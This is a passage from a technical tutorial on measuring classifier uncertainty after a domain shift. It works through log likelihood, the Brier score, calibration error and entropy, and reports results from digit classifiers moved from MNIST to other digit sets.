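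Consider two classifiers for ten equally common classes. Model A gives 0.9 to its top class on every image, divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine, and is right half the time. When it is right, the image scores ln 0.9 = -0.105. When it is wrong, the correct class has only 0.1/9 = 0.011, and the image scores -4.500. The mean is

0.5 × (-0.105) + 0.5 × (-4.500) = -2.303,

which is exactly the uniform level.

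Model B gives 0.5 to its top class, divides the other 0.5 equally, and is right 40% of the time. Its images score -0.693 or -2.890, and the mean is

0.4 × (-0.693) + 0.6 × (-2.890) = -2.011.

A's accuracy is ten percentage points higher than B's, but B's log likelihood is 0.29 nats higher than A's. The better choice depends on the use. A program that sorts holiday photographs always acts on the top-ranked class, so it makes fewer mistakes with A. The clinic in the earlier example sends every scan with a confidence below 0.9 to a radiologist. It would send every scan if it used B and none if it used A, even though half of A's predictions are wrong.

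### The best log likelihood at a given accuracy

A's low score could mean that it has learned little about the images or that its confidence is too high. To separate these, we can ask how well a classifier with the same accuracy could score if it gave every image the same confidence c and divided the rest equally. Its log likelihood would be

a ln c + (1 - a) ln((1 - c)/(K - 1)),

where a is the accuracy. The derivative with respect to c is a/c - (1 - a)/(1 - c), which is zero when c = a. So the best constant confidence is the accuracy itself, and the best log likelihood is

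a ln a + (1 - a) ln((1 - a)/(K - 1)).

This is a fairer yardstick than the uniform level because it rises with accuracy. At an accuracy of 1/K the two are equal. (Below that accuracy the formula no longer applies, since a top-ranked class can't have a probability under 1/K.)

| Accuracy | Yardstick, 10 classes | Yardstick, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | -2.303 | -6.541 |
| 30% | -2.149 | -5.446 |
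| 50% | -1.792 | -4.147 |
| 70% | -1.270 | -2.683 |
| 90% | -0.545 | -1.016 |
| 99% | -0.078 | -0.125 |

The yardstick is -1.792 for A and -1.991 for B. A's log likelihood is 0.511 nats below its yardstick, and B's is 0.020 below. If both had the right constant confidence, A would rank first. Temperature scaling, covered in a later section, makes this kind of correction by fitting one number.

The two gaps are one part of a more general decomposition. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how the expected value of any proper score, where lower is better, equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score from always predicting the class frequencies. Discrimination is how much a perfectly calibrated version of the classifier would improve on that score, and miscalibration is how much worse the classifier's actual probabilities score than the calibrated version. If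 each model's errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the NLL splits as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Discrimination | 0.511 | 0.311 |
| Miscalibration | 0.511 | 0.020 |
| NLL | 2.303 | 2.011 |

A distinguishes the classes better than B, but its excess confidence cancels the whole advantage.

A classifier can beat the yardstick by being more confident on the images it is more likely to get right. Suppose a third model is also right half the time, but gives confidence 0.8 to half of the images, where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.2 to the rest, where it is right 20% of the time. Its log likelihood is the average of -0.940 and -2.258, which is -1.599, or 0.193 better than the yardstick for its accuracy. A classifier can also raise its log likelihood by giving more of the remaining probability to plausible alternatives, such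 as 9 for a smudged 4. On the MNIST test set, Bradshaw and colleagues' smaller network had an accuracy of 99.0% and a log likelihood of -0.039, while the yardstick for that accuracy is -0.078.

A classifier that falls well short of the yardstick on a new domain could therefore score better by adjusting its confidence, without changing its top-ranked classes. But finding the right confidence requires labels from the new domain, so the yardstick helps diagnose a result but isn't a score that a user could count on.

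Log likelihood depends heavily on accuracy, even when a model's confidences are good. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) found a correlation above 0.86 between accuracy and log likelihood, and above 0.95 after they tuned each model's temperature. They used images from the original domain, where most models are fairly accurate. A better log likelihood is therefore evidence of better uncertainty estimates only if the tester also compares the models' accuracies.

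### A few confident errors

Log likelihood has no lower bound, so a handful of images can decide the mean. Suppose a ten-class model is right on 990 of 1,000 images and gives the correct class 0.95 each time. On the other ten images, the logit of the correct class is about 50 below that of the top-ranked class, so each of them scores -50. The mean is

0.99 × (-0.051) + 0.01 × (-50) = -0.551.

A model that classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, with a constant confidence of 0.9, has an average log likelihood of -0.545. This is nearly the same as the first model's, even though the first model makes ten errors instead of 100. Those ten errors account for 91% of the first model's total.

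This may be right, since someone who bets heavily on the probabilities can lose more from ten errors at near-certainty than from a hundred at 0.9. But the penalty depends on whether the logit gap was 20 or 50, and few users would treat those differently. In the air pressure study, the logarithmic score favoured wider forecasts than the other proper rules did, with r = 2.41. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this to its harsh penalty for events that were given a low probability, since the five runs had almost no spread in some of their cases.

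The median per-image score shows what happens on a typical image. For the model with ten extreme errors it is -0.051, which shows that the mean reflects a small group of images. However, the median is not a proper score and should not be used to rank models. For the smudged digits, 70% of which are a 4, assigning probability 1.0 to "4" gives the best possible median, zero. The median can also jump when accuracy changes slightly. Model A's median would be -0.105 at 51% accuracy and -4.500 at 49%.

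A trimmed mean, which leaves out the images with the worst scores, has a similar problem. If the tester drops the worst 1% of scores, a model with an error rate under 1% receives no penalty for being certain about its errors.

The mean log likelihood is more informative when reported with the per-image distribution, for example as a histogram or a few percentiles. It is also useful to report the share of images on which the model gave the correct class a probability below 1/K, and the share on which it gave a probability below, say, 0.001. The second share is 1% for the model with ten extreme errors and zero for the model with a hundred milder ones.

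Bradshaw and colleagues also tested hybrid networks that replace the usual last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain far from the training data. The output step of these hybrids gives each of the ten classes a probability of at least about 0.00011, so an image's log likelihood can't fall below about -9.1. An ordinary softmax has no such minimum, so part of a gap in log likelihood between the two types of model may come from this difference alone.

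A tester can check this by applying the same floor to every model's probabilities, replacing each probability p with (1 - e) p + e/K, where e is a small number chosen in advance. With e = 0.001 and ten classes, this lowers any image's score by at most about 0.001 nats and prevents any image from scoring below about -9.2. The model with ten extreme errors then scores -0.144 instead of -0.551. Because the floor slightly changes the classifier, the new score should be reported alongside the original.

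### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik - t_ik)²,

where p_ik is the probability of class k for image i, and t_ik is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The score is strictly proper, like log likelihood, but no image can score worse than 2. Some papers, including those of Ovadia and Ashukha and their colleagues, also divide by the number of classes, which makes the result ten times smaller for ten classes. Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign.

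On the 1,000 images above, the model with ten extreme errors has a Brier score of 0.023, and the model with a hundred errors has 0.189. The first model is clearly better by Brier score, although the two have almost the same log likelihood. Models A and B have Brier scores of 0.900 and 0.811, so B still ranks first. A uniform prediction also scores 0.900, the same as A.

Because the Brier score limits the penalty on each image, it barely changes with the probabilities a model gives to rare events. If 0.1% of X-rays show pneumonia, a model that always gives pneumonia a probability of zero has an expected log likelihood of minus infinity, but its expected Brier score is only 0.000002 worse than that of a model that always gives the true 0.001. Log likelihood is therefore the better measure when the main danger is missing a rare class.

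Ashukha and colleagues found that the two scores were highly correlated across many models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. They tested on the original domain. Confident errors are more common after a shift, so the scores may disagree more often on shifted data. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, because a proper score only guarantees that the true probabilities rank first. A tester who finds such a disagreement should look at the distribution of per-image scores to see whether a few images cause it.

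### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The tester sorts the images into M bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and calculates

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |acc_m - conf_m|,

where n_m is the number of images in bin m, acc_m is their accuracy and conf_m is their average confidence. Model A has all its images in one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.5, so its ECE is 0.4. The ECE of model B is 0.1.

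ECE is easy to interpret, but it is not a proper score. The useless classifier from earlier, which gives every image the overall class frequencies, has an ECE of zero. ECE also evaluates only the probability of the top-ranked class.

The result also depends on the number of bins. If a bin is too wide, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a bin from 0.5 to 1 holds 100 images with confidence 0.6, of which 80% are right, and 100 images with confidence 0.9, of which 70% are right. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the measured error is zero, even though each group is off by 0.2. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the calibration error.

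Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they hold few images. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.8 and each bin contains ten images, the accuracy in a bin will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average by chance, so the ECE will be about 0.10 even though the classifier has no calibration error. With 1,000 images per bin, the ECE would be about 0.01. Small test sets are therefore a particular problem, and many new domains have small test sets.

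*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a squared version of the measure, that this bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of images. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of images. Using the cube root itself would give about 22 bins for 10,000 images and 12 for the 1,593 Semeion digits. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to put the same number of images in each bin. This lowers the bias but does not remove it.

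Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error without bins. For a proper loss such as NLL, this error equals the classifier's loss minus the loss it would have after the best possible remapping of its own probabilities. For model A, the best remapping turns every 0.9 into 0.5 and lowers the loss by 0.511 nats, the same gap as before. Their method extends this idea to other measures, including the absolute difference that ECE uses. It fits a remapping on some of the labelled images and measures the improvement on the rest. A fitted remapping cannot improve on the best one, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true error. In tests where they knew the true calibration error, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two classes and the most accurate of five for more than two.

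In a transfer test, expected calibration error (ECE) is useful alongside accuracy and log likelihood if the tester states the number and type of bins and uses the same binning for every model.

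## Measuring output entropy

Accuracy, log likelihood and ECE all require correct labels. Output entropy depends only on the classifier's probabilities, so a tester can compute it for any image, even one that belongs to none of the classes. For an image with probabilities p_1 to p_K it is

H = -(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_K ln p_K).

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, but code that multiplies 0 by ln 0 will return NaN. Calculating ln p_k from the logits, as with log likelihood, avoids this.

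Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. This maximum is the uniform level with its sign reversed, or 2.303 nats for ten classes. The cat picture from the first section, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, has an entropy of 0.832 nats, against a maximum of 1.099 for three classes. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy, which is 2.3 for the cat picture.

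Models A and B from the previous section spread their probability in the same way on every image, so their mean entropies are easy to calculate:

A: 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 4.500 = 0.545

B: 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 2.890 = 1.792

A is as uncertain as a choice among 1.7 equally likely classes, and B as a choice among six.

Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If a classifier for 1,000 classes gives its top class a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.325 when one other class has the remaining 0.1, and 1.016 when the other 999 classes share it equally. Some papers use variants that treat these small probabilities differently, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines several of them. Collision entropy, for example, is -ln(p_1² + … + p_K²), which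 differs little between the two cases (0.198 and 0.211). A tester should state which formula the results use.

Very different predictions can have the same mean entropy. On a ten-class domain, a mean of 0.69 nats could come from a classifier that splits its probability evenly between two classes on every image, or from one that puts all its probability on one class for 70% of the images and predicts a uniform distribution for the other 30%. A rule that sends every image with an entropy above 1 nat to a person would send none of the first classifier's images and 30% of the second's. It is therefore best to report a histogram of the entropies for each new domain, alongside one for the original domain's test set. The histograms need the same bins from 0 to ln K, and should show shares of images rather than counts because the domains differ in size.

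### NLL minus mean entropy

Entropy is the average NLL a classifier would have if its probabilities were correct. Among images to which a fully calibrated classifier assigns the same probabilities p, a share p_k belong to class k, and each of those has an NLL of -ln p_k. The average NLL over all images with probabilities p is therefore the sum of -p_k ln p_k over the classes, which is H. This holds for every p, so a fully calibrated classifier's mean NLL equals its mean entropy, apart from sampling noise.

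*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes a decomposition that gives the same result. It splits NLL into the miscalibration from the previous section and the mean entropy of the true class frequencies. A calibrated classifier has no miscalibration, and its stated probabilities are the true frequencies, so its NLL equals its mean output entropy.

NLL minus mean entropy measures a classifier's overconfidence. It is positive when the classifier's loss is higher than its own probabilities imply and negative when the loss is lower.

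| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 2.303 | 2.011 |
| Mean entropy | 0.545 | 1.792 |
| NLL minus mean entropy | 1.758 | 0.220 |

(The last digit for B reflects rounding.) A's 1.758 is much larger than its miscalibration of 0.511 nats in the previous section because miscalibration counts only the fall in NLL from correcting A's confidence to 0.5. The correction would also raise A's entropy by 1.247, which accounts for the difference.

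Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, propose this quantity as a calibration measure called Entropic Calibration Difference. They object that ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, because they consider overconfidence much worse. With their measure and two classes, a correct prediction at a confidence of 0.78 contributes about -0.28, the lowest possible value, while a wrong prediction at 0.99 contributes 4.55.

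Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2023), in *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models*, use the same difference, NLL minus entropy, to measure excess confidence on single images. They prove that it is never negative when the correct class has a probability of 1/K or less, because the NLL is then at least ln K and entropy cannot exceed ln K.

A difference near zero between NLL and entropy does not prove that a classifier is calibrated. A uniform prediction over K classes has an NLL and an entropy of ln K whatever the labels are, and overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. Sumler and colleagues recommend checking individual confidence bins to tell a calibrated classifier from one that is only uncertain.

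Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, make the same comparison for language models, which act as classifiers when they predict the next word or word fragment. They measure entropy on text the model generates and NLL on human text. Before instruction training, models of up to about 70 billion parameters had higher entropy than NLL, and the gap grew with the length of the text. Errors accumulate because the models take their own slightly wrong output as input for the next prediction. Instruction training lowered the entropy but raised the NLL, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Image classifiers do not take their own output as input, so their errors cannot accumulate in this way.

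### When high entropy is good news

Ovadia and colleagues note that entropy is not a proper scoring rule, so it cannot rank classifiers by itself. A classifier that always gives every class equal probability has the highest possible entropy but is useless. When Ovadia and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers from SVHN, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of the methods they compared. Deep ensembles, however, were the most robust to dataset shift.

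The value of high entropy depends on whether the classifier's top-ranked class is right.

| | Top-ranked class is right | Top-ranked class is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | Best outcome: the user can act on the prediction | Dangerous: the error gets past any check based on uncertainty |
| High entropy | Wasteful: a person reviews a correct prediction | Acceptable: a person can catch the error |

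To fill in this table for a new domain, you need labels and a cut-off between low and high entropy. The cut-off should come from the original domain, for example the entropy that 5% of its test images exceed. Suppose classifiers P and Q each label 700 of 1,000 new images correctly, and each has output entropy above its cut-off on 300.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy, right | 640 | 490 |
| Low entropy, wrong | 60 | 210 |
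| High entropy, right | 60 | 210 |
| High entropy, wrong | 240 | 90 |

A user who acts on the 700 low-entropy predictions makes 60 mistakes with P and 210 with Q. Q is wrong on 30% of images both above and below its entropy cut-off, so its entropy provides no information about its errors.

A rise in entropy from one domain to another is desirable only if errors also rise. If accuracy stays at 99% while mean entropy climbs from 0.05 to 1.0, the classifier has become needlessly uncertain, and NLL minus mean entropy will probably be negative. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training for high entropy can do harm. They trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with an added reward for uniform predictions on unrelated images. The second network was better at detecting unrelated images in most tests, but its accuracy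 on shifted images of the familiar classes was more than 10% lower.

### Spotting unrelated images

When an image belongs to none of the classes, every confident prediction is wrong, so high entropy is always preferable. Testers can use entropy to detect unrelated images by flagging any image whose entropy exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms on familiar images but misses more unrelated ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of unrelated images flagged against the share of familiar images flagged, over all thresholds.

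The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unrelated image has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. Suppose three familiar images have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and two unrelated images have 0.5 and 1.5. The unrelated image has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

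The same calculation can compare wrong predictions with right ones on a labelled domain. Based only on whether each image is above the cut-off, P's AUROC is 0.86 and Q's is 0.50.

AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, but a real system has to choose one. Many papers therefore also report the share of unrelated images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports both measures for ordinary networks, using confidence rather than entropy as the detector's score.

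| Training images | Unrelated images | Mean confidence on them | AUROC | Share that pass as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.654 | 0.972 | 12.1% |
| MNIST | EMNIST (letters) | 0.821 | 0.883 | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 0.764 | 0.856 | 71.5% |

An AUROC of 0.85 may look respectable, but at this threshold the CIFAR-10 network accepted almost four in five house numbers as familiar.

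A detector's usefulness also depends on how common unrelated images are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unrelated, and the detector flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 60 unrelated images and 495 familiar ones, so only about one flag in nine is correct. The section on temperature covers a further problem with comparing the AUROC of different models.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar images

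A classifier should give a high-entropy output for a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, no matter how many digits it has trained on. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training images, and more data would reduce it. Entropy can be high for either reason.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. It combines the 60,000 ordinary MNIST training images with 60,000 ambiguous ones, which the researchers made by using a generative network to blend pairs of MNIST digits. They sampled several labels for each ambiguous image from the probabilities of an ensemble of digit classifiers, and used disagreement within the ensemble to remove junk images.

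In networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to MNIST, output entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. But on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, entropy ranged from low to high, so it could not distinguish clothing from digits. An entropy of 0.7 might come from a shoe or from a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Ordinary MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, so an image with high entropy is usually an unfamiliar one, and this weakness is easy to miss.

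This can cause problems when entropy is used to choose which images people label next. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a pool of 1,000 ordinary MNIST digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When they chose the images with the highest entropy for labelling, the network's accuracy peaked at about 50%. A second network reached 70% with 240 labelled images when they chose the ones with the lowest feature density. They computed feature density by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class in the network's internal features and measuring how well a new image's features fitted those distributions.

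Li and colleagues found the same confusion in photographs. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, and classifiers were more uncertain about these than about other ImageNet pictures. Scores based on that uncertainty barely separated them from pictures of classes outside ImageNet, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Unrelated images also often had low uncertainty. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, 14 networks accepted more than 60% of unrelated images on average.

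They argue that no better formula will fix this. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes both from aeroplanes, and an aeroplane may have features that the network strongly associates with cats or dogs. Entropy measures uncertainty about which class is correct, assuming that one of them is. But they find that pretraining on many classes generally helps, because it gives a network more features for telling images apart.

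Entropy separation is still a common test. In *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026) trained small networks on MNIST and reported clearer entropy separation between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as one of their improvements. Such a test would be more informative if it included ambiguous digits.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that classifiers built from ReLU units, a very common type, eventually become more certain as images move away from their training data, although one might expect them to become less certain.

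1. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For any given image, each unit is therefore either on or off.
2. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants. Its logits are z = Vx + a, where x is the list of pixel values, V is a matrix and a is a list of constants. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.
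3. Now multiply every pixel by a growing factor α, which moves the input outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
4. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is α(v_k - v_l)·x + (a_k - a_l), where v_k is the row of V for class k. If the rows of V all differ, then for almost every x one class has the largest v_k·x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
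5. As the gaps grow, the probability of the leading class approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0.

Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing a gap that grows without limit by a fixed number leaves it growing without limit.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, since pixel values have a maximum. To see whether it matters in practice, Hein and colleagues brightened random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The median brightening factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, and each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

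These images were designed to cause the failure. On unbrightened noise, the MNIST network's mean confidence was 0.463, much lower than its 0.821 on letters. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 0.825, higher than on the photographs of CIFAR-100. Distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to how confident a network will be on a particular unrelated collection. The theorem also covers only piecewise linear networks, which excludes vision transformers because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

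Other designs become uncertain far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that if each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training images, all the logits approach zero far away and the prediction becomes uniform. The Gaussian-process hybrids that Bradshaw and colleagues tested use a similar idea but measure distance between the network's features. An unrelated image can have features like those of a familiar one, which Mukhoti and colleagues call feature collapse.

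### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

A deep ensemble offers a way to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Let p_m be the probabilities from member m of an ensemble of M networks, and let p̄ be their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The entropy of the ensemble is the average entropy of its members plus their disagreement, which is how far they lie from the average prediction. Here are two images that an ensemble of two networks cannot decide between two classes.

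| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average member entropy | Disagreement | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged digit | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Shoe | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.693 |

The average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions is meant to measure how ambiguous an image is, since well-trained networks should all be unsure about a smudged digit. Disagreement between the members is meant to measure how unfamiliar the image is, because the training data constrains them to agree on familiar images but leaves them free to differ on unfamiliar ones.

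The split also helps explain why a single network's entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that if two images have the same ensemble entropy, at least one member has a lower entropy on the image that the members disagree about more. In the table, either member alone would be almost certain about the shoe. A tester with only one network can't know in advance whether that network behaves this way.

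Disagreement has worked less well on larger images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine unrelated image collections. The table shows the averages.

| Score | AUROC | Unrelated images that pass as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 62.1% |
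| Average member entropy | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Disagreement | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.882 | 58.0% |

Disagreement did worse than the entropy of one network because the members were often individually unsure about the unrelated images, and networks that each spread their probability widely cannot differ much. Since ensemble entropy can't exceed ln K, disagreement is at most ln K minus the average member entropy. The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best score. Its makers chose images that a network was confidently wrong about. Xia and Bouganis suggest that ensembles detect unrelated images better mainly because their members make different detection errors, which averaging reduces.

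Li and colleagues add that this kind of disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, because more data leaves less doubt about the right weights. With unlimited data it would vanish, even though unrelated images would still exist. In their experiment with an approximate Bayesian method, which averages over many plausible settings of the last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew.

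Average member entropy isn't a reliable measure of ambiguity either. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, note that it may be higher or lower than an image's true ambiguity, depending on which networks are in the ensemble. They compared nine ways of combining the members' predictions into an uncertainty measure and found that none was best for every task. Testers who use an ensemble should therefore save each member's probabilities, because average member entropy can't be calculated from the averaged probabilities alone.

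## Moving digit classifiers from MNIST to three other digit sets

Bradshaw and colleagues used the first transfer test to compare plain digit classifiers with hybrids, in which a Gaussian process replaces the last layer of the network. They expected the hybrids to be less confident on digits unlike those in MNIST. On the two harder digit sets, the hybrids had higher log likelihoods than the matching plain networks. But a plain network was the most accurate model on all three new sets.

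### A Gaussian process as the last layer

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. An ordinary last layer fits one function to the training data, whereas a Gaussian process weights all possible functions by how plausible they are given that data. At any input, the values of these functions follow a normal distribution. Its mean is the prediction, and its variance measures the uncertainty.

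A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. The hybrids use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x') = σ_f² exp(-‖x - x'‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where ‖x - x'‖ is the distance between the points, ℓ is the lengthscale, and σ_f² is the variance before training. Two points much closer than one lengthscale have nearly the same value, and two points several lengthscales apart have almost independent values.

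Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing, so the hybrid measures distances between features. It works in three steps.

1. A convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, turns it into a list of features.
2. Ten Gaussian processes, one for each digit, take this list as input. Each gives a mean and a variance for its digit's score.
3. An output rule turns the ten uncertain scores into probabilities, based on how likely each score is to be the highest.

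A simplified example with two classes shows the effect of distance. Suppose the only training image belongs to class A, so its scores are fixed at 1 for A and -1 for B. With σ_f = 1, let k be the kernel's value for the training image and a new image. The new image's scores for A and B then have means k and -k, each with variance 1 - k².

| Distance from the training image | Mean score for A | Variance | Probability that A's score is higher |
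|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 lengthscales | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.996 |
| 1 lengthscale | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.860 |
| 2 lengthscales | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.577 |
| 3 lengthscales | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.506 |

Three lengthscales away, the model gives each of two classes a probability close to 0.5. With ten classes, each probability would approach 0.1, provided all ten processes start with the same mean and kernel. An ordinary linear last layer, by contrast, usually becomes more certain with distance. Bradshaw and colleagues illustrated the difference with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane, where the RBF hybrid's confident predictions did not extend as far as those of models with a linear last layer.

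An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row for each training image. The computation grows with the cube of the number of images, which limits the method to a few thousand images. The hybrids instead summarise the training set with 100 inducing points, which are artificial data points whose positions are adjusted during training. The network and the Gaussian processes are trained together to maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the training labels. This bound is the expected log likelihood minus a penalty for departing from the starting assumptions. Combining a network and a Gaussian process in this way is called deep kernel learning.

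### Four models and three test sets

The team built a plain and a hybrid version of two networks.

| Model | Convolutional layers | Units in the hidden layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plain | 2 | 1,024 | softmax |
| Small hybrid | 2 | 1,024, then 100 | Gaussian processes |
| Deeper plain | 4 | 200, then 200 | softmax |
| Deeper hybrid | 4 | 200, then 50 | Gaussian processes |

The deeper pair is the fairer comparison because both models have the same number of layers, whereas the small hybrid has a hidden layer that the small plain network lacks. In a separate experiment on MNIST alone, adding this layer to the plain network helped somewhat, but the hybrids still did better. The transfer test did not include that version, so the extra layer may account for part of the small hybrid's advantage there.

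The small models trained for 6,000 steps on batches of 250 images, and the team kept the version with the lowest error on 5,000 held-out training images. The deeper models trained on batches of 128 for 50 passes through the data.

All four models then classified the three converted sets from earlier: ANOMNIST (900 digits, all in one person's handwriting), Semeion (1,593) and SVHN (26,032).

### The results

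Each cell gives the accuracy, then the log likelihood.

| Model | MNIST | ANOMNIST | Semeion | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plain | 99.0%, -0.039 | 78.1%, -1.125 | 24.9%, -9.609 | 30.4%, -4.687 |
| Small hybrid | 99.3%, -0.038 | 83.1%, -0.818 | 32.0%, -2.841 | 27.6%, -2.151 |
| Deeper plain | 99.6%, -0.021 | 88.9%, -0.456 | 45.0%, -4.836 | 37.1%, -2.837 |
| Deeper hybrid | 99.4%, -0.040 | 86.7%, -0.864 | 31.7%, -3.458 | 23.2%, -2.599 |

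On MNIST the four models are within 0.6 percentage points of each other in accuracy and 0.02 nats in log likelihood. Nothing in those scores hints at the differences on the new sets. The log likelihood drops, in nats, are:

| New domain | Small plain | Small hybrid | Deeper plain | Deeper hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANOMNIST | 1.086 | 0.780 | 0.435 | 0.824 |
| Semeion | 9.570 | 2.803 | 4.815 | 3.418 |
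| SVHN | 4.648 | 2.113 | 2.816 | 2.559 |

The hybrid drops less than its plain counterpart in five of the six comparisons. The largest difference is between the small models on Semeion, where the geometric mean probability of the correct class falls from 0.96 for both to 0.00007 for the plain network and 0.058 for the hybrid.

The deeper plain network was the most accurate model on every new set, with a 13-point lead over the next best on Semeion, but its log likelihood was worse than that of either hybrid on both Semeion and SVHN. A user who always acts on the top-ranked class would therefore prefer the deeper plain network, while one who relies on the probabilities would have reason to prefer the small hybrid on those two sets.

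The constant-confidence yardstick separates these two aspects. It is the log likelihood a classifier would have if its confidence on every image equalled its accuracy.

| New domain | Model | Log likelihood | Yardstick | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semeion | Small plain | -9.609 | -2.211 | -7.398 |
| Semeion | Small hybrid | -2.841 | -2.121 | -0.720 |
| Semeion | Deeper plain | -4.836 | -1.897 | -2.939 |
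| Semeion | Deeper hybrid | -3.458 | -2.125 | -1.333 |
| SVHN | Small plain | -4.687 | -2.143 | -2.544 |
| SVHN | Small hybrid | -2.151 | -2.180 | +0.029 |
| SVHN | Deeper plain | -2.837 | -2.042 | -0.795 |
| SVHN | Deeper hybrid | -2.599 | -2.229 | -0.370 |

Only the small hybrid on SVHN beat its yardstick, and the margin was small. On Semeion even that model was overconfident, since it could have reached a log likelihood of about -2.12 at the same accuracy. The deeper plain network had the best yardstick on both sets, so with the right constant confidence it would have had the highest log likelihood of the four models, but finding that confidence requires labels from the new domain. On ANOMNIST, the mildest shift, all four models were within 0.2 nats of their yardsticks, and the deeper plain network led on both measures.

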